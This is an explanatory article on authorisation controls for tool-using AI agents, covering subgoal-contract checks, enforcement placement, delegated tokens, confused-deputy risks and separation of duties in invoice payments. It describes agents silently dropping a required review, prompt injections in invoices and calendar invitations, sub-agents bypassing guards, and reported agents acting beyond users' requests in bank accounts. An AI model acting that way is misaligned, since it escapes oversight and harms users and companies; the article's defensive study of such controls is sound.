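*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) studies this problem with an example from software deployment. An agent is investigating why a new software release failed. It may select a version, record a review of that version, and send production traffic (requests from real users) to it. In the safe run, the agent selects an unreviewed version, records the review and then sends the traffic. In the unsafe run, it sends the traffic without recording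 a review.

The last action is identical in both runs, so a check that only compares the current action with a fixed list must treat them alike. It either lets unreviewed software reach users or blocks the safe run too. Zhu and Wang prove that no check of this kind can avoid both errors.

The paper focuses mainly on how an agent comes to skip the review. During a long task, an agent revises its plan and sets itself new subgoals. In the unsafe run, it adopts an easier test of success, "production responds", and its plan no longer includes the review. Nobody authorised that change, although the task permits each remaining action.

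Zhu and Wang therefore check the plan as well as the actions. Before the agent starts, the user approves a structured contract that specifies the permitted sequences of actions, the forbidden outcomes, the resources the agent may use, and obligations such as the review. When the agent proposes a new subgoal, software outside the model compares it with the contract and rejects any subgoal that would widen the task. Just before each action takes effect, the software checks again that the action fits the current plan and that neither the policy nor the relevant facts have changed. Neither check relies on the agent's written reasons.

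To test this, they wrote 48 task templates, half of them modelled on tasks from public benchmarks. Each template had a harmless version and a version that drifted outside the contract. They ran all 96 cases under six kinds of control, and the harmless versions finished under every one. The drifted versions came out very differently:

| Control | Drifted cases blocked in time, of 48 | Drifted cases that reached a forbidden state |
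|---|---|---|
| List of permitted actions | 4 | 33 |
| Permitted actions and resources for each goal | 9 | 33 |
| Declared purpose of each step | 9 | 33 |
| Check of the final result | 4 | 33, all detected afterwards |
| Full history and planned actions | 37 | 0 |
| Zhu and Wang's complete mechanism | 48 | 0 |

The check with the full history missed 11 cases, though none of them reached a forbidden state. Five used resources outside the contract, five relied on an outdated authorisation, and one combined several subgoals without the required evidence.

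The perfect score shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often it would stop a real agent. No live model chose the actions, and the same researchers wrote both the cases and the mechanism, which checks the features that the cases vary. The comparison is more useful because it shows what each type of control fails to detect. A final check, for example, found all 33 forbidden outcomes, but only after they had happened, which is too late to stop a payment.

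The method also requires someone to write the contract in a form software can evaluate. Zhu and Wang do not study how to translate contracts from ordinary language into that form. Invoices are easier than most cases because they involve few steps and accountants already know the right order.

### Where to put the check

An *enforcement point* is the place in the software where an action waits for an authorisation decision. Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in where to put it. A check closer to the model has more information about the task, including why the agent is trying to make the payment, but is easier to avoid than a check closer to the point of payment.

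| Placement | Information available | What can bypass it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Everything the model reads, including forged text | The model misreads or ignores the instructions |
| Guard beside the model | The requested tool and its arguments; the history of the task, if other software supplies it | Another agent or a script calls the tool directly |
| Tool wrapper or gateway | The exact arguments, the credential and sometimes the grant | The agent uses a different tool for the same job, or the tool has hidden side effects |
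| Receiving service | The final operation and the service's own records | The agent uses a valid credential for the wrong purpose, or pays through another service |
| Operating-system sandbox | Files, programs and network connections | The agent sends a harmful request over a permitted connection |

Instructions in the prompt, such as "never release more than €5,000 without approval", are worth having because they reduce the number of bad requests, but they leave the decision to the model. If a forger sends 100 invoices whose small print each has an independent 2% chance of fooling the agent, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

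A guard beside the model is separate software that inspects each proposed tool call. It can block the release of a €48,200 payment only if the request passes through it. If the agent hands the job to a second agent that calls the payment tool directly, the guard never receives the request.

A wrapper is code around a single tool, while a gateway handles calls to several. Either can check the exact amount of a payment and enforce the €5,000 limit, whatever the model has been told. They are less useful for rules that depend on what happened earlier in the task, unless other software gives them that information. A wrapper around the payment tool can't stop the agent from opening the bank's website in a browser.

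The receiving service, here the payment system and behind it the bank, is the last place where anyone can stop the action. A check there applies to every request, including those that bypassed the guard and the gateway. But the service can often identify only who holds the credential. The bank can confirm that the company's payment system sent the instruction, but not that a finance manager approved it.

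A *sandbox* is a restricted environment in which the operating system limits the files, programs and network addresses that the agent can use. For the invoice, it can block every address except the gateway's, including the bank's website, so that the agent can reach the money only through the gateway. The sandbox can't distinguish a good payment from a bad one, since both travel over the same connection.

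Surapani and colleagues compare several placements by tracing a constructed example in which a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. The grant covers only reading that week's calendar. The assistant reads the calendar and finds an invitation containing an instruction to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The software labels the invitation as untrusted. When the assistant tries to fetch the salary from the personnel system, the check denies the request because it lies outside the grant and untrusted text prompted it. The check denies the assistant's attempt to email the outside address for the same reasons, and records the decision so that the user can review it.

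The outcome of the email request depends on where the check sits:

- A guard beside the model can block the email, but unless other software passes on the label, it can't tell that the request came from the invitation. If a second agent calls the email tool directly, the guard has no effect.
- A wrapper around the email tool can apply a rule against outside recipients, but it can't distinguish this email from one that the user really wanted to send.
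- A gateway at the email service receives a valid credential and an outside address. Without more information, it has to block all outside email or let this one through.
- A guard that manages the whole task and keeps the labels has enough information to make the right decision, but only the email service can be sure of stopping a request that went around that guard.

The paper concludes that the placements should be combined. For the invoice, this could mean a guard that follows the task, a gateway that applies the five conditions, a sandbox that blocks other routes, and a final check in the payment system.

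The calendar assistant can refuse every action that an invitation prompts and still write its summary. But a ban on acting on untrusted text would stop all of an accounts-payable agent's work, because an outsider's document prompts every payment it makes. The company instead needs a separate rule for each argument, such as condition 3 for the bank account.

### Keeping the decision outside the model

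Surapani and colleagues argue against making any model's judgement the final control, for example by asking a language model whether each payment complies with the policy. Nobody can prove that a model will follow the rules for every possible input, and its agreement leaves no record of a policy decision. They add that training rewards a model for a measurable stand-in for what its developers want, so its aims may differ from those of the person who gave it the task. They still regard better training as a useful first filter, because it leaves fewer bad requests for the other controls to stop.

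The usual alternative is a *policy engine*, a separate program that computes decisions from written rules. The enforcement point sends it the facts about a request as structured data, the engine evaluates them against the policy, and the enforcement point acts on the decision. The same facts and policy always produce the same decision. The company can change the €5,000 limit in one place without modifying the agent, and an auditor can read the rule that applied on a given day.

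Oracle has built a prototype of this kind, the Intent Authorization Engine, around the open-source policy engine Open Policy Agent. On its engineering blog, Oracle describes a user who has permission to read and delete files and asks an agent to show this month's sales report. The prototype fixes the request as the agent's task, with a time limit. It then runs two separate checks on each action, first whether it fits the task and then whether company policy allows it.

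Oracle gives three examples. Reading the sales report passes both checks, and the request goes on to the storage service, which applies its own permissions. Deleting the report fails the first check because the user didn't ask for it, even though they could have deleted the file personally. Reading another team's private report might pass the first check, since it is also a report, but the second check blocks it under company policy. The second check therefore helps when the task is interpreted too loosely. This is a vendor demonstration, not a released product, and the blog post gives no test results.

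The first check depends on translating "show me this month's sales report" into a precise list of permitted actions. Surapani and colleagues warn that if the same language model does the translation, it helps write the policy that governs it, and a manipulated prompt could widen its authority from the start. They suggest asking the user to approve the proposed permissions, or using templates that the company has already approved. Templates are less flexible, but they suit repetitive jobs such as paying invoices. The head of finance can approve the five conditions once, and the agent then supplies little more than an invoice number.

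## Whose authority does the agent use?

Condition 1 of the payment policy requires the payment system to know which agent is making a request and whether its grant is in force. How much the system can know depends on how the agent logs in. Suppose Ana, a finance officer, wants the accounts-payable agent to handle the €48,200 invoice. Companies use three arrangements:

- *The agent logs in as the user.* Ana gives the agent her password, or runs it on her own computer under her account.
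- *The agent uses a shared account.* Several agents and scripts use one powerful account, often through an *API key*, a long secret code that a program presents instead of a password.
- *The agent acts under its own identity on behalf of a named user.* The agent has its own credentials, and each request also names Ana.

| Arrangement | What the payment system can check | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
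| Logs in as Ana | Whether Ana may do this | Ana did it |
| Shared account | Whether the account may do this | The finance service account did it |
| Own identity, on behalf of Ana | Whether the agent may do this, whether Ana may, and whether she delegated it | The accounts-payable agent did it for Ana, under a particular grant |

If the agent logs in as Ana, the log can't settle a later dispute over who did what. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that such a log doesn't distinguish between an employee's own action, one the agent took for the employee, and an unexpected route the agent chose. Borrowed logins can also defeat maker-checker controls. If a manager has lent the agent a password too, the agent can enter a payment as Ana and confirm it as the manager, and the log will show two different people.

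A shared account hides even more. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that an API key doesn't prove who is using it. Anyone who obtains the key can therefore use the service, usually with broad access. People often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. If five agents share a key, the company also can't withdraw one agent's access without cutting off the other four.

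NIST recommends the third arrangement, in which each agent has its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. The Australian Signals Directorate paper, written by six cyber agencies, also recommends that companies keep a register of approved agents and refuse any agent or key that isn't on it. Some cloud services already support this arrangement. According to documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, its software can pass a user's identity along with an agent's request, so that other services apply the user's permissions without the agent holding the user's credentials.

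This takes more work to set up, and an old payment system that accepts only a username and password can't record both the user and the agent. An agent that runs every night without a user still needs someone accountable for it, so the log can name its owner.

### AI agents in American bank accounts

In October 2026, Axios reported that AI agents were operating inside customers' accounts at major US banks. Axios reporter Madison Mills said in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that in many cases customers had given an agent their username and password, which breaks the banks' terms of service. In those cases, the agent was acting with only the customer's permission.

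Axios also made the more serious claim that some agents had done things their users never asked for, such as contacting a bank's call centre. Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* notes that this claim rests on unnamed sources at several banks. Mills was cautious, telling CBS News that Axios had found evidence of what "appeared to look like" unauthorised actions. She added that the agents were not hacking or emptying accounts. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had seen no unauthorised agent activity on its platforms.

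The borrowed logins make the claim hard to confirm. According to Mother Jones, a senior bank official, also unnamed, told Axios that banks struggle to tell an agent the customer has authorised from one that has gone rogue. Both appear in the bank's log as the customer. An investigator would need the agent's own records, which another company may hold, to find out what the customer had asked for.

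The evidence for the banks' response is better. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that the brokerage Charles Schwab turns major agents away every week. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, put the number of blocked attempts in the "tens and twenties". Citigroup said it does not let outside agents log in to customer accounts or make transactions there directly. Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said on 13 October that the bank would not let in just any outside agent. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* quotes his warning that there "could be thousands" of rogue agents, which was not a count.

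Borrowed logins therefore lead banks to shut out useful agents along with dangerous ones. Citigroup still allows limited read-only access through approved data-sharing companies, and Schwab is developing a connection that lets agents look up balances but not move money. David Sacks, the White House AI czar, argued that banks should support agents that customers have authorised, and suggested read-only access as an option. A customer's password can't limit an agent to read-only access, because it also allows payments.

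The customer may also bear the loss if an agent sends money to the wrong place. Engadget considers a refund highly unlikely because the customer handed over the login voluntarily, but IBTimes UK says responsibility would depend on the circumstances, the law and the contracts involved.

### The confused deputy

Giving the agent its own identity makes the log more accurate, but the agent may still have rights that the person making a request lacks. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*, described this danger using a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to the directory where it kept its usage statistics, which also held the billing records.

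Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output. One user gave it the name of the billing file. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions, which allowed it, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. It used its own authority to keep statistics and the user's to save the output, but it couldn't specify which it was using for a particular write. He favoured *capabilities*, which are unforgeable references that identify a file and carry permission to use it. To direct output to the billing file, the user would have to pass the compiler a capability for that file instead of typing its name, and this user had none.

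The Australian Signals Directorate paper describes the same pattern in an invented procurement department. A company gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the log looks legitimate because a trusted agent performed each action.

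The same paper gives a simpler example that needs no break-in. An agent that installs security updates has permission to write almost anywhere on the company's computers. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install an update and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting records that the employee could not have deleted directly, because its own permissions allow the deletion and nobody checks the employee's.

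### Where four permissions overlap

The remedy is to let the agent do only what all four of the relevant limits permit:

allowed = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ organisation's policy ∩ task grant

The symbol ∩ means "the overlap of". Zhou and Zhang likewise limit any task grant to what the organisation's policy allows. The agent's own rights set a further limit, whichever user it is working for.

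Suppose Ana keeps the right to approve payments for herself and delegates only their preparation, for one supplier. The four limits are:

- *Ana* may read invoices and purchase orders, prepare payments of any size, and approve payments of up to €10,000.
- *The agent* may read invoices and purchase orders and prepare payments to any supplier. It also works for the personnel department, so it may read the payroll file.
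- *The company* allows payments only to accounts in the supplier directory, and allows staff and agents to read payroll data only on its own systems.
- *The task grant* lets the agent prepare payments to the supplier of the €48,200 invoice until Friday, and read the documents it needs for this.

| Request | Ana | Agent | Company | Grant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare €48,200 for the supplier, to the account in the directory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
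| Prepare the same payment, to an account not in the directory | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Deny |
| Approve €8,000 for the supplier | Yes | No | Yes | No | Deny |
| Prepare €900 for a different supplier | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Deny |
| Read the payroll file on the company's own system | No | Yes | Yes | No | Deny |

The payroll request is another example of the confused deputy problem. The agent could read the file, but Ana couldn't, so a request on her behalf fails. Her €10,000 limit doesn't apply to the first request because that request only prepares the payment. A manager with a higher limit still has to approve the €48,200 payment.

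The payment system should work out the overlap at the time of each request. If Ana moves to another department on Wednesday, she loses her right to prepare payments, and the agent can no longer use it, even though the grant runs until Friday.

Limiting an agent to the rights it shares with the user can be too strict. This rule would have stopped Hardy's compiler from keeping its statistics, because ordinary users had no right to write to the statistics file. The accounts-payable agent might also need to add an entry to a register that Ana can't edit. The company can give the agent a separate right to add entries to that register, as long as neither a user nor an invoice can redirect those entries to another file.

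The overlap also doesn't prevent mistakes within its limits. If the agent misreads an invoice from the right supplier and prepares a payment of €84,200, the payment is within all four limits. An approver or a check against the purchase order has to catch the error.

### A token for the invoice

The payment system can apply these limits only if it can identify both Ana and the agent. A common way to provide this information is OAuth, a standard that lets a program use a service without having the user's password. The program instead presents a *token*, a digitally signed record of what it may do. The tokens come from an *authorisation server* run by the company or its identity provider.

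An extension called OAuth Token Exchange lets a program trade one token for another. For the invoice, it works like this:

1. Ana logs in, and the software that runs the agent receives a token for her.
2. The agent sends the authorisation server two tokens, a *subject token* for Ana, whose authority it wants to use, and an *actor token* for itself.
3. The server checks both tokens and the company's policy, then issues a new token that names Ana as the subject and the agent as the actor.
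4. The agent presents the new token to the payment system, which verifies the signature and records both names.

The standard also allows *impersonation*, in which the new token names only Ana. The log then can't show whether she or the agent acted, just as if she had shared her password, so a company should require the form of token that names both.

The second extension, Rich Authorization Requests, describes the permitted action in detail. Ordinary OAuth permissions are short labels called *scopes*, such as "payments", which may cover every payment a company makes. NIST explains that concern about such broad, fixed scopes led to the extension. A program can use it to ask for permission to perform one action on one resource. A simplified token for the invoice might contain:

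| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Subject | Ana |
| Actor | Accounts-payable agent |
| Intended service | Payment system |
| Expires | Tuesday, 11:30 |
| Action | Prepare a payment |
| Resource | The supplier's invoice |
| Amount | €48,200 |
| Payee's account | Ending in 4471 |

If small print on the invoice persuades the agent to enter a different account, the request no longer matches the token and the payment system refuses it. The agent can't edit the token either, because any change would invalidate the signature. It could, however, present the token twice before 11:30, so the payment system still needs the single payment reference that prevents duplicates. (Purchases by agents can use a related signed record called a payment mandate.)

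Neither extension works out the overlap of the four limits. A badly configured server could issue a token for every payment Ana may prepare. Each service also has to define its own detailed actions, so the authorisation server and the payment system must agree on what "prepare a payment" means.

A thief could also copy the token. Most tokens are *bearer tokens*, which work for anyone who holds them. Another OAuth extension, Demonstrating Proof of Possession, makes a copied token useless on its own by requiring the sender to prove that it also holds a secret cryptographic key. A short expiry time limits the damage if both the token and the key leak. On 15 September 2026, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

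### Handing work to a sub-agent

An agent may pass part of its work to other agents. The accounts-payable agent might ask one sub-agent to extract the figures from the invoice and another to compare them with the purchase order. Neither needs the right to prepare a payment, so each hand-over should reduce the authority:

| Holder | Authority |
|---|---|
| Ana | Read invoices and purchase orders; prepare payments of any size; approve up to €10,000 |
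| Accounts-payable agent | Read documents and prepare payments for one supplier, until Friday |
| Matching sub-agent | Read one invoice and one purchase order, for ten minutes |
| Extraction sub-agent | Read one invoice, for two minutes |

If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to pay a forger, the extraction sub-agent may be misled by it but cannot make payments. It can still return a false amount or account number, so the accounts-payable agent must treat the result as coming from an outside document.

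CAPMAS, one of the research systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, uses *macaroons*, which are tokens whose holder can add restrictions but not remove them. The accounts-payable agent could add the restriction "this invoice only" before passing its token to the sub-agent, which could not remove it. The cryptography guarantees only that a token's authority never grows. In some systems a language model chooses the initial permissions, and if it grants too many, the cryptography does not remove the excess.

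Narrow grants of authority can also add up to a broad one. Suppose an agent with a €10,000 budget gives each of three sub-agents a €10,000 budget. No sub-agent has more authority than the agent did, but together they can spend €30,000. The sub-agents therefore need a combined spending limit.

Withdrawing authority is also difficult. If Ana cancels the grant at 11:00, a sub-agent whose token lasts until noon may keep working. The service could check each request with the authorisation server, or the tokens could expire after a few minutes. Two users may also have authorised the same sub-agent. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that lets a shared agent keep its access while at least one independent chain of authorisation remains valid. The sub-agent still shouldn't use the other user's grant to finish Ana's work.

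The six agencies recommend banning agents from changing their own privileges. They also recommend banning agents from passing on authority without approval, unless the grant has an expiry time and the system records the whole chain of grants. Current standards only partly support such chains. Token Exchange can list earlier actors in a token, but under its rules services must treat that list as information only and base their decisions on the current actor and the token's main contents. The payment system can therefore log the chain, but it can't use the list to verify that each hand-over reduced the authority.

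NIST mentions a further specification, Transaction Tokens, which is meant to carry the original authorisation along a chain of people and agents so that authority shrinks at each step. According to Zhou and Zhang, the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Agent-to-Agent, which connects agents to one another, standardise authentication and broad scopes but not detailed limits on each operation. A working group of the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that the infrastructure for detailed permissions is still maturing, and that what companies have put in place falls short of what users and agents expect.

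### When other people can read the answer

The rules so far limit what an agent may do for one user. An agent in a shared chat channel may be authorised to fetch a document for the person it represents and still disclose it to everyone else in the channel. Kolhe (2026), in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, retells a scenario from an OpenID Foundation white paper. A chief financial officer connects an agent to a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and the agent reads files with the officer's rights.

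A junior analyst in the channel asks about the quarter's pay budget. The agent fetches the budget, the pay plans and a list of executives' salaries. The check passes because the chief financial officer is allowed to read all of them. The agent then posts its answer in the channel, where everyone can see the chief executive's salary.

Kolhe extends the overlap rule to the audience. Before fetching anything, the software checks who is in the channel and which files they may all read. The agent receives a token for those files only, so it never receives the salaries. Kolhe prefers this to filtering the finished answer, by which point the agent already has the secret. He works for Okta, which sells software for this purpose, and the article reports no tests of the method.

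A drawback of this rule is that if one temporary contractor joins a channel of finance managers, the agent can use only what the contractor may read. It could send the full answer privately to the manager who asked, if that manager has the right to see it. A check at the time of posting also doesn't cover people who join later, who may be able to read old messages.

Kolhe links the scenario to four serious security flaws from 2025, but they are not all the same problem. In one, an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, send confidential data to an attacker by putting it in a web address, even if the victim never opened the email. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. Checking the members of a channel would not have stopped this, because the attacker wasn't a member. The software has to check every destination, including web addresses. Another flaw,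 in ServiceNow's business software, let an attacker impersonate a user by knowing only their email address, which is mainly a failure of authentication.

### NIST's project on agent identity

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence proposed a project to work out how existing identity standards can apply to agents. The concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), consists mostly of questions. How should systems handle an agent acting on someone's behalf? How can a company apply least privilege when it can't predict what the agent will need to do? How can an agent prove its authority for a particular action, and how can a log link that action to a human authorisation?

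The paper lists OAuth and several other standards as candidates for the project. The plan was to start with agents inside companies, where the company controls both the agent and the systems it uses, and to leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk by one of the paper's authors.

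The August blog post drew on those responses. On 27 October the project published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a post by Booth and three co-authors (2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Under these principles, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. A log that the agent can't alter should record its actions. The principles also separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it chooses to attempt.

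According to Biometric Update, stopping a confused deputy takes several of these principles together, including delegation, least privilege and access decisions that are always the same for the same facts. NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology don't yet fully meet every principle. It plans to demonstrate the principles with commercially available products and then publish a practice guide with working examples. The October principles cover both consumers and companies. The planned demonstrations include consumer settings, where the customer chooses the agent and the bank has little control over how the agent identifies itself.

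## How are duties divided among people, agents and software?

The four limits on a grant apply to one request at a time, so they don't stop one person from performing conflicting duties across separate requests. Suppose Ana may approve payments of up to €10,000, and the agent may prepare payments on her behalf. If the agent prepares an €8,000 payment for her and she then approves it, both requests pass, even though Ana is responsible for both steps of a control that needs two people. To prevent this, a company has to decide which duties conflict, and its payment system has to track who did what on each invoice.

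### The Clark–Wilson model

In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson compared military computer security, which mainly protected secrets, with commercial practice, where falsified records were the greater worry. *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*, a 1990 conference paper by Nash and Poland, identifies two mechanisms at the centre of the resulting model.

In a system built on *well-formed transactions*, users can change important data only by running procedures that someone has certified as correct. In accounts payable, a clerk can run "enter invoice", which adds the debt to the ledger and links it to a purchase order, but can't open the ledger and type in a new balance. The system keeps a list of permitted combinations of user, procedure and data. One entry might allow the accounts-payable agent to run "enter invoice" on the invoices of one subsidiary.

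The other mechanism is separation of duties, which the model extends to the procedures themselves. Whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. Otherwise a programmer could certify a release procedure that skips the approval for one supplier, and then use it to pay that supplier. Simon and Zurko (1997) point out in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* that the model did not record who had certified each procedure, so a security administrator had to remember this and enforce the rule by hand.

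In the Clark-Wilson model, an AI agent can be a user but not a certified procedure. Clark and Wilson required any procedure that takes in outside data to turn every possible input into a valid record or reject it. A programmer can show that a short program does this with an amount and a supplier number, but nobody can show it for a language model that reads emailed invoices. The agent should therefore only propose the figures, and a fixed "enter invoice" procedure should check them and write the record.

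### Static and dynamic separation

*Static* separation gives conflicting duties to different people permanently. If entering and approving invoices conflict, the constraint is:

> Nobody who may enter invoices may approve any invoice.

*Dynamic* separation lets one person hold both duties, but not use both on the same transaction:

> Nobody who entered this invoice may approve this invoice.

Under the dynamic rule, Ana can enter one supplier's invoice in the morning and approve a different one in the afternoon.

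Nash and Poland argue for the dynamic rule with an example from a purchasing department. Clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorise payment. A static rule would confine each group to its own step. In real offices, an idle purchasing officer helps enter a backlog of invoices, and a supervisor verifies a complicated invoice. But the officer never verifies an invoice that he entered, and the supervisor never authorises one that she verified.

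To enforce separation of duties, Nash and Poland attach a label to each invoice, with a space for the name of the user who performs each step. Before a step runs, the system checks that the user may perform that kind of step and that their name isn't already in another space. If someone changes the invoice in a way that invalidates an earlier step, the system clears that step's space and somebody has to repeat the step. For the €48,200 invoice, changing the payee's account from 4471 to 9020 would erase the manager's approval.

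Some weaker rules are also called dynamic separation. Simon and Zurko describe one that only stops a user from having two roles active at once, so a user could enter an invoice in one role, then switch to the other and approve it. Another variant only stops one person from performing every step on the same invoice, so someone could enter and approve it as long as a colleague released the money. A company that wants an independent approval has to specify which pairs of duties conflict.

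### A conflict table for accounts payable

Companies draw up their own conflict tables. One for supplier payments could look like this, with each cell showing the kind of separation that the two duties need:

| | Create supplier | Enter invoice | Approve | Release payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Enter invoice** | Static | | | |
| **Approve** | Static | Dynamic | | |
| **Release payment** | Static | Dynamic | Dynamic | |
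| **Reconcile** | No conflict | Static | Static | Static |

Creating suppliers needs static separation because a supplier record affects every later invoice. An employee could add a fake supplier in March and enter its first invoice in June, and the invoice's history might not show who added the supplier. Reconciliation also needs static separation because it covers a whole month of payments, so anyone who handled one of them would be checking their own work.

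Combining the remaining pair of duties, maintaining supplier records and reconciling the bank statement with the ledger, is safer than it looks. Someone who only maintains supplier records does not write to the statement or the ledger, so a payment to a fake supplier would appear in both and match, no matter who did the reconciliation. Preventing that fraud depends on the purchase order and the approver.

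The company can now assign the five duties:

| Duty | Who or what performs it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Create supplier | Carla, a finance officer | Carla |
| Enter invoice | The accounts-payable agent | Alice, its accountable owner |
| Approve | Ben, a finance manager | Ben |
| Release payment | The payment system (fixed software) | Dana, who administers it |
| Reconcile | A matching program (fixed software); Carla investigates differences | Carla |

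An agent is suited to entering invoices because suppliers lay them out in hundreds of ways. Releasing a payment requires no interpretation, so fixed software can do it. The agent may request the release, but the payment system determines whether the policy's conditions are met. The table needs a third column because Dana could change those conditions.

### Different names, same person

Suppose Alice sets up a second agent to approve payments, with its own login and entry in the company's register of agents. When the first agent enters the €48,200 and the second approves it, the payment system's records show two principals, so the payment passes a rule that compares account names. But Alice wrote the instructions for both agents. She could tell the second to approve everything from a friend's company. Even if she is honest, she could write the same mistaken belief about the supplier into both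 sets of instructions.

Simon and Zurko wrote in 1997 that systems must separate duties between users, not just between the principals that act for them. Agents can also undermine this separation without anyone planning it. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, quotes an industry analysis which warns that agents can approve their own requests by routing them through one another. Jing also cites Microsoft's Cloud Adoption Framework, which recommends using several agents where compliance rules require duties to be divided, such as one agent to prepare financial transactions and another to validate them. That arrangement separates duties only if different people control the two agents.

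Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) reach the same conclusion in general terms in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, a preprint from a security company. The number of components does not matter if one party controls them all. A second component adds nothing if the party that controls the first can change the second's rules, produce all the inputs it accepts, switch it off or bypass it. Alice can do the first three to her checking agent.

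The company therefore needs a rule about people:

Each step should have a list of the people behind it: anyone who performed it and, for any agent or software that performed it, the accountable owner, anyone else who can change its instructions or permissions, and the user it acted for. Nobody may be on the lists for two conflicting steps.

In symbols, where ∅ means that the overlap is empty:

people behind one step ∩ people behind the other = ∅

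The list includes the user as well as the owner because they may be different people. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) distinguishes ownership of an agent (the power to keep it running or stop it) from the agent's mandate (its authority to act for someone). A software vendor, for example, might own an agent that acts for a customer. For the €48,200 invoice, Alice owns the agent and Ana gave it the task, so neither may approve the payment.

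Three assignments show how the rule works. In each one, Alice's agent prepares the payment for Ana:

| Approver | People behind the preparation | People behind the approval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's checking agent | Alice, Ana | Alice | Refuse |
| Ben | Alice, Ana | Ben | Accept |
| Ben's checking agent, whose instructions Alice can edit | Alice, Ana | Ben, Alice | Refuse |

The third assignment is an easy mistake to make, because the person who knows most about agents often has editing rights over all of them. Removing Alice's access to Ben's agent would satisfy the rule, but Ben would still need to know how well the agent checks.

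The rule also affects payments of €5,000 or less, which no manager approves individually. Whoever signed off the limit approved them in advance. In the example, the head of finance signed off the limit and also gave the agent its grant, so a second senior manager should sign off the limit.

The payment system has to store the names with the invoice at each step. If it only looked up the agent's current owner, Alice could transfer the agent to a colleague at 10:00, approve the payment at 10:05 and take the agent back at 10:10.

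A company's register of agents should name an owner for each agent, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) adds that each entry should record the body that approved the agent's authority, a reference for that approval and the next review date. Such records are often missing. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), written from experience in regulated finance, describes access reviews that found permissions on agents' service accounts that no job role could justify. The role system assumed that every account belonged to an employee with a job description.

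### Administrators and other shortcuts

The rule would block almost every payment if it applied to everyone with technical access, because somebody administers the login service that both Alice and Ben use. To find out which kinds of access matter, Wu and colleagues list every route by which an action could happen, including updates, password recovery and emergency overrides, and then find the smallest groups of parties who could complete each route.

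They tried this on a protocol from their own company, Havenlon. The ordinary route needed five separately controlled parties, but a route that involved replacing a certificate needed only three. They worked from the protocol's design, and their preprint does not establish how a deployed system would behave.

Normally, the agent must enter the €48,200 payment, Ben must approve it and the payment system must release it. Suppose Dana can also reset Ben's password. She could then log in as Ben, approve a payment and release it, and would need only the agent to enter it. If she can also write directly to the payments database, she doesn't need the agent either, so the smallest group that can make a payment is Dana alone.

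A company needs administrators, but it can require a second one to confirm any reset of an approver's password and any direct change to the database. It can also send Ben a message, through a channel that Dana doesn't run, each time someone approves a payment in his name.

Independence also comes in degrees. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) gives a reviewer 0 for checking their own work, 1 for belonging to the same reporting line and 2 for working in a separate organisation. If Alice and Ben have the same boss, Ben's approval scores 1. He satisfies the accountable-owner rule, but the boss could put pressure on both of them. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing the people for each operation at random, so that two people planning a fraud could not count on being assigned the same transaction. The payment system could pick the approver this way from the eligible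 managers, which would also prevent Alice from sending every invoice to a friendly one.

### Duties around the agent itself

Alice's power over the agent comes from several separate duties, and the company can divide those too:

| Duty | What someone could do with it alone | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Write the instructions | Tell the agent to treat one supplier's invoices as already checked | Alice |
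| Set the permissions | Let the agent edit the supplier directory | A security administrator |
| Deploy new versions | Put instructions into use that nobody has reviewed | A release manager |
| Keep the logs | Remove the record of a payment | Internal audit |

Dana should not set the agent's permissions, because she would then be behind both the entry and the release of each payment.

Duties should be separated for the instructions agents follow, as they are for payments. In *ContextNest* (2026), a design for managing the documents that agents rely on, the person who publishes a version can't be its author, even if that person is a senior reviewer. The software enforces this rule in the interface that programs use to change a document's status, as well as on the screen. Hiding the "publish" button from Alice would not stop a program running under her login, just as the Melbourne gym's website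 did not stop an agent that bypassed it.

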